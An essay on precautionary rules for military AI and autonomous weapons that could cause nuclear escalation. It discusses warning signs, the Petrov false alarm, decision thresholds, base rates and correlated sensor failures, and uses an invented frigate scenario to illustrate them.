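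The Arms Control Association expects mobile launchers on land to become vulnerable sooner than submarines. Tracking submarines across oceans still depends on immature technologies, such as detecting small magnetic disturbances. Launchers on land are easier to find because swarms of reconnaissance drones can search for them while software combines the results with radar and satellite data. A country with such launchers might respond by putting more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning, before the incoming attack lands, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

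In a crisis, a launcher's owner might mistake reconnaissance drones for armed ones, or a faulty drone might crash into the launcher. The Arms Control Association warns that the owner could take such an accident for the start of a pre-emptive attack.

Unarmed underwater drones can also lead to escalation. A frigate captain may regard using them to follow a submarine as routine surveillance, but if the submarine carries nuclear missiles, the country that owns it may conclude that the captain's navy is preparing to sink it. The rule should therefore cover tracking as well as weapons. A minister or senior commander should decide whether to track the submarine, since there are usually hours or days to make the decision.

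Navies would resist this restriction because they track submarines partly so that they can destroy them if war comes. A drafter could preserve some of that ability by letting established peacetime tracking continue and requiring approval to start new tracking, or to move closer, once a crisis has begun. A sudden change is more likely than continued tracking to look like preparation for an attack.

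### Decision-support systems

The software that labels the captain's radar contacts is a decision-support system, and so is software that proposes targets to planners ashore. The Arms Control Association describes how the planners' software could fail when one nuclear-armed state plans limited strikes on another's conventional forces at the start of a conflict. Human planners would normally check whether any strike might seem to threaten the other state's nuclear forces. Software with poor code or incomplete training data could give that concern too little weight and recommend hitting a command post that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. If the weapons are also autonomous, the planners and the weapons' operators may each assume the other has checked.

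A human still approves the plan, but Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure can make this approval little more than a formality. Their main example is Israel's reported use of targeting software in Gaza. Anonymous military sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each recommendation from a program called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The magazines also reported that the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

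The Israeli military has disputed this reporting, and Gaza was not a confrontation between nuclear powers. If the accounts are accurate, they show that approval can become a formality even when there is plenty of time to consider a target, because commanders imposed the hurry themselves. Amoroso and colleagues add that officers can blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation, but take the blame themselves if they wrongly override it.

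This is a problem for any rule that relies on an officer's approval. If the frigate's officer sees only the label "attack drone", her 30 seconds of review add little. Amoroso and colleagues want people to be able to judge whether the software's inferences are true, foresee the effects of acting on them, and reject its advice. They also suggest designing the software to slow users down when the stakes are high.

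The rule could require the officer to check the slow object against one source that does not depend on the label, such as an interceptor's camera or a radio call. It could also require staff to compare every target proposed by strike-planning software with a list of sites connected to nuclear forces. A planner with a day to spare can do both checks properly, but an officer facing a missile may have time only to trust the label or ignore it, so her navy has to test the software thoroughly before she sails.

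### Early warning within nuclear command and control

Early-warning systems detect missile launches and alert national leaders. A mistake here could do more harm than one in any other class of system, because it reaches the people who can order a nuclear response. Supporters of AI in these systems expect it to reduce errors and to process sensor data faster, which would give leaders more time.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that using machine learning to detect launches would give leaders more time to decide. Trials can show that a system is right in nearly all cases, but not whether a particular alert is one of the exceptions. Researchers who deliberately try to fool machine-learning systems have found that the systems make mistakes no human observer would make. The systems' workings are also hard to inspect, so it takes time to find out why one has raised an alert. People would have to verify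 each alert, which could use up the time the software saved. If the software detected a launch three minutes sooner but checking took five minutes longer, leaders would have two minutes less to decide.

Relevant training data is also very scarce, so developers would have to use simulations. The Arms Control Association points out that software trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks could learn patterns that mean nothing in practice. It might then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack. An enemy could also tamper with the training data.

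The Arms Control Association recommends keeping warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person must carry information from one to the other. This separation suits an absolute rule because it has few drawbacks. But the person must know enough to doubt the alert. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov knew enough to doubt a false alarm that an officer who merely retyped the warning would have passed on.

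### What existing rules already require

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version still appears to be in force while an update is pending. When the first version came out in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists reported that its aim was to limit failures that could cause "unintended engagements", roughly meaning attacks on things the operators did not intend to hit. The listed causes include malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks.

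This aim helps prevent accidental escalation but does little about inadvertent escalation, in which the weapon hits what its commander selected. The directive has no separate test for how the other side might react.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A panel of three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development, and a slightly different panel must approve them again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases, but a recent law requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

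The directive exempts weapons from the senior review if they defend a crewed ship or staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, an operator supervises them, and their targets are objects and not people. Phalanx qualifies. The frigate's interceptors probably do not, because they leave the ship, protect other vessels and could shoot down a crewed aircraft. Weapons that can only attack targets or "specific target groups" chosen by an operator are also exempt. Just Security notes that the department has not made clear how narrow such a group must be, so whether a search weapon gets a senior review could depend on how its maker describes the target.

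The U.S. Department of Defense directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. Submarine-tracking drones, contact-labelling software and early-warning software could all contribute to a nuclear war without being covered by it.

The update may not change this. The public text of the White House memorandum that ordered it does not mention escalation or nuclear weapons, although the memorandum also called for a classified annex. In a letter about the update, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that begin with a targeting recommendation. He also warned that adversaries could trigger incidents by manipulating systems the military had fielded hastily. Congress may act separately. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee voted in June for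 legal requirements on human judgment, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a broader commitment in a 2022 paper, which Shanahan quotes. They promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" could extend the commitment beyond the launch order to early warning and intelligence analysis. But the commitment does not specify what the humans must be able to check.

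Fewer texts contain this promise than one might think. The Arms Control Association attributes a similar recommendation to the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, but Shanahan reports that the wording was in a draft and that the published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons. The Biden administration repeated the promise in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security, but the June 2026 memorandum rescinded the policy that the framework accompanied, along with "associated guidance". Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 still calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal it.

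The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed the strictest limits on autonomous weapons themselves. In a 2021 position paper, it called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, and restrict how long, how widely and on what scale militaries use the rest. The ICRC lists conflict escalation among the dangers, but its limits mainly protect civilians and combatants. A predictable weapon can still cause escalation. For example, a Harpy-type drone that reliably attacks radars would pass a predictability test, but the other government's response would be uncertain.

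### The dispute over breadth

Shanahan considers nuclear operations perhaps the best case for applying the precautionary principle to AI, and he interprets "nuclear operations" broadly. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. He wants governments to examine all of these, including language models that staff use for routine analysis, because small errors can accumulate and leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they read.

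AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that this field worries too much about machines launching nuclear weapons. It contends that no elected leader would hand over the most important decision of their life, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Instead, the essay favors regulating weapons that give leaders less time to decide, such as hypersonic missiles.

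The essay is persuasive about delegation, although the procurement study is limited evidence because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret requirements. Shanahan largely agrees, having seen no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision-making. They disagree mainly about influence. The essay considers it very unlikely that a leader would consult an AI about a nuclear strike, but an AI can influence a leader who never consults it. An analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence, and the summary might reach the president's briefing without any mention of the model. The essay accepts that such models are entering military systems and make errors. This is a good reason for the rule to cover decision support, even if nobody ever delegates a launch.

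A ban on AI ordering a nuclear launch is still worth including, because a state that never planned to allow this gives up nothing by agreeing. But a rule limited to that ban would cover only the least likely route to catastrophe.

CSIS's broader proposal, to treat the whole software-run kill chain as a weapon system, would usefully bring targeting software under weapons policy, but it would still miss an early-warning system that never selects a target. Shanahan's approach would include that system. But almost any military software can affect a nuclear decision somehow, and a rule that covered all of it equally would be impossible to follow.

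The drafter can avoid this by defining the rule's scope by the decisions a system could affect. The rule would apply to any system whose output could contribute to an attack on a nuclear-armed state's forces, a move towards its nuclear forces or warning systems, or a report to leaders that an attack is under way. It would normally exclude software that schedules engine repairs, but would cover the analyst's summary if that summary fed into such a report. Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would help reviewers trace such summaries, though they would probably miss some.

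The strictness of the rule should depend on both the possible harm and the time available to decide. Early-warning systems combine the worst possible harm with very little time, so most of their precautions have to be built in before any alert arrives.

| Class | Possible harm | Time available | Strictness of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point defence | Shoots down a crewed aircraft | Seconds | Light when firing; firm on when the crew may use automatic mode |
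| Autonomous weapons that search for targets | Destroy a radar or command post that also serves nuclear forces | Minutes to hours before launch; perhaps none afterwards | Strict on area, duration and targets; strictest near nuclear forces |
| Conventional systems that threaten nuclear forces | Make a state fear losing its ability to retaliate | Usually hours or days | Strict; senior approval for new or closer tracking in a crisis |
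| Decision-support systems | Lead people to approve an escalatory attack | Seconds at sea; hours or days in planning | Varies with the decision; an independent check wherever time allows |
| Early warning | Prompts nuclear retaliation after a false alarm | Minutes | Strictest; separate from launch authority, with an informed human check |

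## Naming the warning signs, and the objection that the rule is too vague

The order built from Steel's and Sunstein's ideas applies when there is "specific evidence that an attack could lead to catastrophic escalation". Nobody on a ship's bridge can directly observe whether an attack could do that, so two competent officers in the same strait could both obey the order and act in opposite ways. One considers the crisis between two nuclear powers and the possibility that the object has a crew, and requires approval for every shot. The other considers the convoy and the object's missing identification, sees no sign that anyone has moved a nuclear weapon, and lets the interceptors fire on their own. If an inquiry could not find either officer in breach, the order has not changed what they did.

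Critics make the same complaint about precaution in environmental law. Treaties and declarations contain 14 different formulations of the principle, by one count. In 2002 the legal scholar R. B. Stewart reduced them to four basic versions. Under the mildest, uncertainty about a risk does not automatically rule out regulating it, and the navy could keep the automatic setting. The strictest prohibits an activity unless its proponent shows that it carries no appreciable risk of harm. This would rule out the automatic setting, because nobody could show that it carries no appreciable risk of war.

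Courts can make such a principle more definite. In *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council*, an Australian judge held that the duty to take precautions arises only when there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about it. But a court can hear experts for days on whether a threat is serious, while the captain has 200 seconds, so somebody has to turn the phrase into a list of observable events before she sails.

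### Escalation ladders

The best-known existing list comes from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose *On Escalation* (1965) described a ladder from a disagreement between states to all-out nuclear war. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), it has 44 "rungs" in seven groups. The rungs include "Super-Ready Status", "Large Conventional War" and "Barely Nuclear War" (Baloogan Campaign Wiki, *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*). RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* reports that the ladder quickly became the main way American leaders and analysts pictured escalation. Experts have recently returned to it to consider how the conflict in Ukraine might turn nuclear, according to the magazine Prospect.

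A drafter could tie the rule to a rung on Herman Kahn's escalation ladder and write, "Once the crisis reaches Super-Ready Status, an officer must approve every shot." Kahn would probably have advised against this, since he meant the ladder as an aid to understanding, not as a rigid template for every crisis. The rule also assumes that everyone can tell which rung they are on.

The two sides in a conflict may disagree about what counts as escalation. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese forces made extensive use of Laos and Cambodia before American forces began major operations there. Yet, as RAND points out, many people, and the United States itself, regarded the American operations as a significant escalation. Governments and publics on the same side can also disagree. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some Americans proposed a no-fly zone, which would have meant being ready to shoot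 down Russian aircraft. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder*, supporters presented it as a humanitarian mission without substantial risk, while NATO leaders rejected it because they thought escalation would be hard to control.

Some escalation also happens gradually, without any one action crossing a clear threshold. American submarines did little damage to Japanese shipping early in the Second World War and had destroyed Japan's economy by the end of it, but RAND finds no single action that fundamentally changed the conflict. A state can also escalate gradually on purpose. According to a separate RAND report, Russia, China and Iran have each acted in ways that stop short of war but push back the point at which the United States would fight a major one.

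Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, argues that the escalation ladder depends on expectations of proportionate response and on ideas of deterrence that rivals may not share. Rivals also have no common understanding of where newer tactics such as cyber attacks belong on it. She expects some crises to jump from low-level hostility to strategic conflict, as if through a wormhole. A CSIS commentary similarly finds that the ladder does not easily fit the rivalry between India and Pakistan.

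These are good reasons not to write an order that depends on a crisis's rung on the escalation ladder, but they matter less for an order that names particular events. Officers can agree that a missile has destroyed an early-warning radar even if they disagree about which rung that belongs on. The drafter can therefore drop the ranking and list events that are likely to make a nuclear-armed government fear for its forces or to increase the chance of a mistake.

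### Five signs and their innocent causes

For each event, the drafter needs to know who can see it, how fast they can see it, and what harmless cause could produce it. The answers for five plausible signs are roughly these:

| Warning sign | Who can see it | How fast | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state puts its nuclear forces on higher alert | Intelligence agencies; everyone, if the state announces it | At once if announced; otherwise hours, days or never | An exercise |
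| Someone attacks an early-warning sensor | The sensor's owner and the attacker | The owner notices the failure at once, but may need hours to find the cause | Power failure, software fault, space debris |
| A rival stops answering calls | Whoever is calling | Minutes | Broken equipment, or an officer waiting for instructions |
| Fighting breaks out near a nuclear base | The forces involved, if they know the base is there | Seconds or minutes | The attacker wanted to hit something else nearby |
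| A system operates outside the conditions of its trials | Its crew, or monitoring software | Seconds, if the navy recorded those conditions | Unusual weather that the system handles perfectly well |

Exercises seriously complicate the first sign. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, recounts that in November 1983 NATO held an unusually realistic exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Kremlin misread it as a possible prelude to a nuclear attack. There are also real alerts, as in October 1962, when the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 2 during the Cuban missile crisis. DEFCON 2 is the level just below readiness for imminent nuclear war, and according to Hersman, the United States has raised its forces to that level only once. Even a purely defensive alert is a reason for care, because a government that expects an attack is more likely to mistake an accident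 for one.

The captain would probably be among the last to hear about an attack on a sensor. If her own side carried it out, secrecy might prevent headquarters from telling her at all. The rule should therefore require headquarters to announce that a warning sign is present, though headquarters need not explain why.

A list of nuclear bases will miss mobile launchers, and many relevant sites are not purely nuclear. As Hersman notes, states increasingly combine conventional and nuclear warning systems, and some missiles can carry either kind of warhead. The list has to include these shared sites, even though this puts more targets off limits.

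The last sign concerns the navy's own equipment, not the rival's intentions. It is on the list because the label on the captain's screen is less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The navy can use this sign only if it recorded the weather, traffic and jamming in which it tested the interceptors.

A warning sign still counts even if it could have an innocent explanation, because a precautionary rule doesn't require proof. The rule's threshold sets how much evidence is enough. But the drafter should check whether one innocent cause could produce several signs at once. A solar storm might disrupt both radio and radar on the same afternoon, and an officer who counted these as two independent warnings would overestimate the danger.

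The rule also needs to require someone to declare the alert over after each warning sign. Otherwise, the captain may still be following the precautions weeks later, and her crew will start to ignore them.

### What Petrov saw

The case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a missile warning in 1983, is a good test of whether a written list of warning signs could include what an experienced officer notices. Arab News retold the case in September 2026 as a lesson for military AI.

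Staff in Petrov's bunker near Moscow checked warnings from satellites that watched American missile fields and had joined the command system only that year. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet Union wanted these satellites because its ground radars could not detect warheads until they rose above the horizon, which might leave leaders 15 minutes to decide. The satellites could extend this to perhaps 30 minutes.

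Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", then reported four more launches and changed the message to "missile strike". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled being instructed to base his decision on the computer readouts. The instructions set no limit on how long he could think, though he knew that every second mattered. He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the alert was false at 50-50. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right.

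Forden and colleagues think that the satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. This could happen only near the autumn equinox, and that autumn may have been the new system's first in service. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle. Russia Matters reports that programmers also rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. It also mentions an earlier American error, in 1960, when a warning radar mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile.

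Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. Physics Today identifies the small number of missiles as the main one, since he expected a real attack to involve a barrage. That expectation came partly from his training, which according to Korducki had taught him to expect hundreds. It would be a mistake to turn this into a rule that a report of fewer than, say, 50 missiles is probably false. A real attack could be small if it were aimed only at a capital, and false alarms can also show large attacks, as American warning computers did in 1979 when they wrongly reported a large-scale Soviet attack.

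Petrov also knew that radar operators had seen nothing. A rule could include this cue by requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor, but it would have to account for timing. If the satellites gave 30 minutes' warning and the radars gave 15, the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack too, so the lack of a radar detection would have been good evidence of a false alarm only after that.

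His distrust of the new satellites is easier to write into a rule. An order could forbid officers to confirm an attack based solely on evidence from a system in its first year of service. His remaining reason for suspicion was that the alert had passed all 28 or 29 required checks so clearly. That is much harder to write into a rule, because no sensible navy would order its officers to distrust alarms for being clear.

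A written rule could therefore have captured some of Petrov's reasons, perhaps enough to produce the same decision. But the actual rule was to rely on the computer. Petrov believed that anyone else on his team would have raised the alarm, because the others were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders and he alone had a civilian education. If so, the outcome depended on who was on duty, which supports having better written rules as well as good judgement.

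Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 account, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on the basis of this alert. It moved up the chain automatically, and Petrov could neither order nor prevent a launch. False alarms were relatively common, and the Soviets had procedures for checking them. The leadership could issue a preliminary command, but would decide to fire only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The BBC, by contrast, describes retaliation as almost certain, and the American nuclear specialist Bruce Blair considered the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Podvig's account is the most specific about Soviet procedure. If he is right, written requirements for confirmation protected the world more than Petrov did, although nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed them.

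### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish between a precise rule, such as a speed limit, and a broad standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. The American directive on autonomous weapons uses a standard, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arab News notes that this does not require human control in real time. One commander could decide that appropriate judgment means approving each shot, and another that it means only choosing the patrol area in the morning.

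In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull shows how a commander could turn the standard into specific limits. He imagines a drone that hunts armoured vehicles. In trials it recognises 99 per cent of them but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The commander could fly it only at night, keep it at least 500 feet from schools and give it a smaller munition in towns. These limits would greatly reduce the danger to children without requiring her to approve each attack.

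Trumbull's example is about protecting civilians, and flying at night would do little to calm a government that had lost a warning radar. But the method also works for escalation. A naval staff could start with the duty to avoid provoking a nuclear-armed state and derive from it limits on distance, time and target type.

Those limits will sometimes be wrong. An order not to attack within 30 kilometres of a nuclear base would protect a base that closed last year but not a mobile launcher hidden 40 kilometres away. A standard could cover both cases correctly if the person applying it had the necessary information and time. A rival could also learn where a precise limit lies and exploit it, which is a problem to address when a navy decides whether to publish its rule.

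The officer with 200 seconds has no time to work out what "appropriate" means, so precise rules are usually worth these errors for her. Headquarters has hours to judge whether a rival's alert is an exercise, and a precise definition would probably fail there because no two exercises look alike. The navy can have headquarters apply the standard and send the ship a yes or no.

### Measuring how vague the rule is

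The drafter can partly test whether a rule is too vague to guide action. Ten officers get the list of warning signs, and another ten get only the phrase "signs of catastrophic escalation". All of them read the same 20 written scenarios under the same time limit, and each says privately whether a warning sign is present. If the list is an improvement, the officers who have it should agree with each other more often than the others do.

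Ten officers make 45 possible pairs. If seven answer yes and three answer no, 24 of the pairs agree, or 53 per cent. If nine answer yes and one answers no, 36 pairs agree, or 80 per cent. Some of this agreement would happen by luck, so statisticians often correct for it with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If half of all the answers across the 20 scenarios are yes, officers who tossed coins would agree 50 per cent of the time. Observed agreement of 53 per cent then gives a kappa of about 0.07, barely better than chance, while 80 per cent gives 0.6. Chance agreement depends on the mix of scenarios. If only one answer in ten is yes, it rises to 82 per cent, so a drafter who tested the rule mainly on quiet days would find high agreement even if the officers' answers had nothing to do with the scenarios.

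The scenarios that split officers evenly are the most useful, because they show which wording needs work. The drafter should ask what each officer would do as a separate question, because two officers may agree that a sign is present and still disagree about the response. Rewording the sign would not resolve that disagreement.

High agreement doesn't show that a rule is right. Petrov's colleagues might have scored close to 1 on the Soviet instruction to follow the computer, and by his account they would all have reported an attack that was not happening. The test measures only vagueness, so the drafter has to look for mistakes in other ways.

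### A list for the frigate

A list for the captain might look like this. The distances and times are invented, and a real navy would set them from its own trials and patrol records.

| Warning sign | Who reports it | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A. Either state has raised the alert level of its nuclear forces | Fleet headquarters | Whether the activity is an exercise |
| B. An early-warning radar or satellite has failed because of an attack, or for no known reason | Fleet headquarters | Whether an explanation is good enough |
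| C. The coastal state's naval command has missed two hourly radio calls in a row, after answering earlier ones | Radio operator | Nothing |
| D. The object or the interceptor is within 30 km of a site on the nuclear list | Charting software | Nothing at sea; planners chose the sites |
| E. The object is within 2 km of a route that the coastal state's crewed aircraft have used in the past 30 days | Charting software | Nothing |
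| F. The weather, radio interference or number of radar contacts is outside the range of the interceptors' trials | Monitoring software | Nothing at sea; engineers chose what to measure |
| G. Something else could make the coastal state fear an attack on its nuclear forces | Captain | Everything |

When the slow object appears, the charting software shows it on a usual patrol route, so sign E is present. Whatever they thought about the crisis as a whole, the two officers who disagreed at the start would now both have to recognise sign E, though they might still argue about sign G.

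Signs A and B also require judgement, but headquarters can make those judgements before the object appears. Each announcement should lapse after 24 hours unless headquarters still considers it justified and renews it. People can also disagree about what belongs on the list. A government that wants to use its interceptors freely could shorten the list of nuclear sites, and every captain would then consistently apply a weaker rule.

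It is safer to keep G and limit its effect than to delete it to make the list completely precise. The Soviet engineers did not foresee sunlight reflecting off clouds over Montana, and this list will have gaps too. G could permit, but not require, the captain to add a mild precaution, such as having an officer approve a shot at a slow object. It should never let her ignore signs A to F. Two captains could still act differently under G, but only by being more careful than the rest of the list requires.

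## Setting the threshold

With sign E present, the captain knows that the object may have a crew and that the rule applies. She still needs to know how likely an attack has to be before she may fire. Her evidence can only make an attack more or less likely, but she must either fire or not. Doctors have the same difficulty when they must decide whether to treat a patient on an uncertain diagnosis. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the "critical link" between the evidence and the decision, and the captain can use the doctors' formula to set hers.

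### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that the object is attacking. If the captain holds fire, she makes a mistake only if the attack is real. Call the cost of that missed attack *M*, so that holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. If she fires, she makes a mistake only if the object is harmless. Call that cost *F*, so that firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Firing is the better choice when

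(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If firing wrongly is as bad as missing an attack, she should fire when an attack is more likely than not. If it is nine times as bad, she needs to be 90 per cent sure of an attack.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote it as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating someone with the disease and *H* is the harm of treating someone without it. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *F* gives the captain's formula.

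The formula assumes that the harms stay the same whatever *p* is. In the strait they may change, because a worsening crisis can make both an attack more likely and a mistaken shot more dangerous, so a navy has to recalculate the threshold as the crisis changes. The captain's version also assumes that interceptors always stop an attack and that shooting down a real attacker has no bad consequences. If interceptors stop only 80 per cent of attacks, firing prevents only 80 per cent of *M*, and the threshold rises.

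### What one alarm is worth

The numbers in this frigate example are invented. Suppose one in every 1,000 unidentified objects approaching the convoy is an attack. A sensor and its software raise an alarm for 99 per cent of attacks and for 1 per cent of everything else.

Out of 100,000 such objects, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are harmless. The sensor raises an alarm for 99 of the attacks and 999 of the harmless objects. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are genuine, so after one alarm *p* is about 9 per cent. The sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, but attacks are so rare that most of its alarms are false.

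If a second sensor is just as accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, both will raise an alarm for about 98 of the 100 attacks, but for only about ten of the 99,900 harmless objects. When both raise an alarm, *p* is therefore about 91 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the base rate, which is the probability that an object is an attack before any alarm sounds. On a quiet day, when perhaps one object in 100,000 is an attack, two alarms raise *p* to only 9 per cent. If the rate were one in 100, a single alarm would raise *p* to 50 per cent.

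False alarms also use up a crew's attention. If a fleet's software checks 10,000 harmless tracks a day, one sensor gives 100 false alarms, and two independent sensors that must agree give one. The navy could make a single sensor stricter instead, but it would then miss more attacks. If a stricter setting cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent but detected only 80 per cent of attacks, one alarm would raise *p* to 44 per cent, and one attack in five would trigger no alarm. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) describes the same trade-off in a physics measurement, where requiring decisive evidence reduces the detection rate to below 40 per cent. It adds that a military false alarm might mean shooting down one's own pilot, so choosing a setting involves values as well as statistics.

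Checking a warning against a second sensor can rule out most false alarms. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada. From 1977 to 1983, a single sensor system gave between 43 and 255 indications of a possible attack each year, 999 in all, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). A second system appeared to confirm only six of them, and there was no attack in those years.

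### Adding the risk of catastrophe

*F* has two parts. One is the direct harm of destroying a patrol aircraft and killing its crew. The other is the chance that this leads to catastrophic escalation, *e*, multiplied by the cost of the catastrophe, *C*:

*F* = direct harm + *e* × *C*

Suppose a missed attack does 100 units of harm, a mistaken shot does 10 units of direct harm, and a catastrophe does 1,000,000. The choice of unit doesn't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratios between these harms.

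| Chance that a mistaken shot leads to catastrophe (*e*) | Cost of firing wrongly (*F*) | Threshold | Are two independent alarms enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 | 52% | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,010 | 91.0% | No, just short at 90.75% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,010 | 99% | No |

With these numbers, one alarm is never enough. Even if catastrophe were impossible, the threshold would be 10/110, or 9.1 per cent, and one alarm gives 9.0 per cent. Whether two alarms are enough depends on *e*. The captain should fire if *e* is 1 in 10,000 and hold fire if it is 1 in 1,000, but most people would find it hard to say which of these a remote risk was nearer to.

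The warning signs on her list affect different parts of the calculation. A higher nuclear alert, a damaged warning radar, a silent naval command and a nearby nuclear site are all reasons to use a larger *e*. Sign E, the usual patrol route, lowers the base rate of attacks because more of the objects there are ordinary aircraft. Under sign F, conditions outside the interceptors' trials, the sensor's rates of 99 per cent and 1 per cent may no longer hold.

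Treating tension only as evidence of an attack would be a mistake. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the likelihood of an attack, and any two of these were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, when intelligence already pointed to an attack, one faulty sensor could therefore be enough to complete the warning. NORAD was even prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. Good intelligence can justify a higher base rate, but a crisis can also raise *e*. If a crisis raises the captain's base rate to 1 in 100 and *e* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, one alarm makes *p* 50 per cent, up from 9, but the threshold rises from 52 to 91 per cent, so *p* is still well below it.

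### When a missed attack could also start a war

So far we have counted only a loss of 100 for a missed attack, but it could also lead to nuclear war if the captain's government retaliates. Let *m* be the chance of catastrophe after a missed attack, so that *M* becomes 100 + *m* × *C*. If *e* and *m* are both 1 in 1,000, *F* is 1,010, *M* is 1,100 and the threshold falls from 91 to 48 per cent, so two alarms are now easily enough.

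The case for holding fire therefore depends on an asymmetry between the two mistakes. When the risk of catastrophe accounts for most of the expected harm from each mistake, the threshold is close to *e* / (*e* + *m*), and the size of the catastrophe hardly matters. A drafter who argues for caution only by describing how terrible nuclear war would be has left out the comparison between *e* and *m*. If *e* is 1 in 1,000, the threshold is 83 per cent when *m* is 1 in 10,000, but 9 per cent when *m* is 1 in 100.

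There is reason to think *e* is often larger than *m*. After a missed attack, the captain's own government decides how to respond and can choose restraint, whereas after a mistaken shot the decision belongs to a rival that has lost a crew and may doubt that the shot was an accident. The difference is probably greater near a warning radar or a nuclear base, because the rival has more to fear. But a government that has just lost ships may find restraint politically impossible, and an attacker that has succeeded once may try again. Whether *e* is larger than *m* could differ between two parts of the same strait.

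### Sensors that fail together

The figure of 91 per cent after two alarms holds only if the sensors make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that whatever fools the first sensor sometimes fools the second. With the same accuracy as before, the results are:

| Chance that the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarm | *p* after two alarms | False alarms from 10,000 harmless tracks |
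|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 91% | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 10 |
| 50% | 16% | 50 |
| 100% | 9% | 100 |

If the second sensor repeats more than about 9 per cent of the first one's false alarms, two alarms together no longer meet even the lowest threshold in the earlier table (52 per cent). If it repeats all of them, its alarm adds no evidence to the first.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines it for digital control systems as the simultaneous failure of two or more components because of a shared cause and something that links them to it. In the strait, the cause might be heavy rain, jamming or an unusual aircraft. The link might be a shared antenna, or two programs trained on the same recordings. The nuclear power industry has studied such failures since the 1970s because they can make a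 spare useless, as *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* (Rausand and Lundteigen) explains.

Buying software from two companies may not prevent both systems from making the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had each picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

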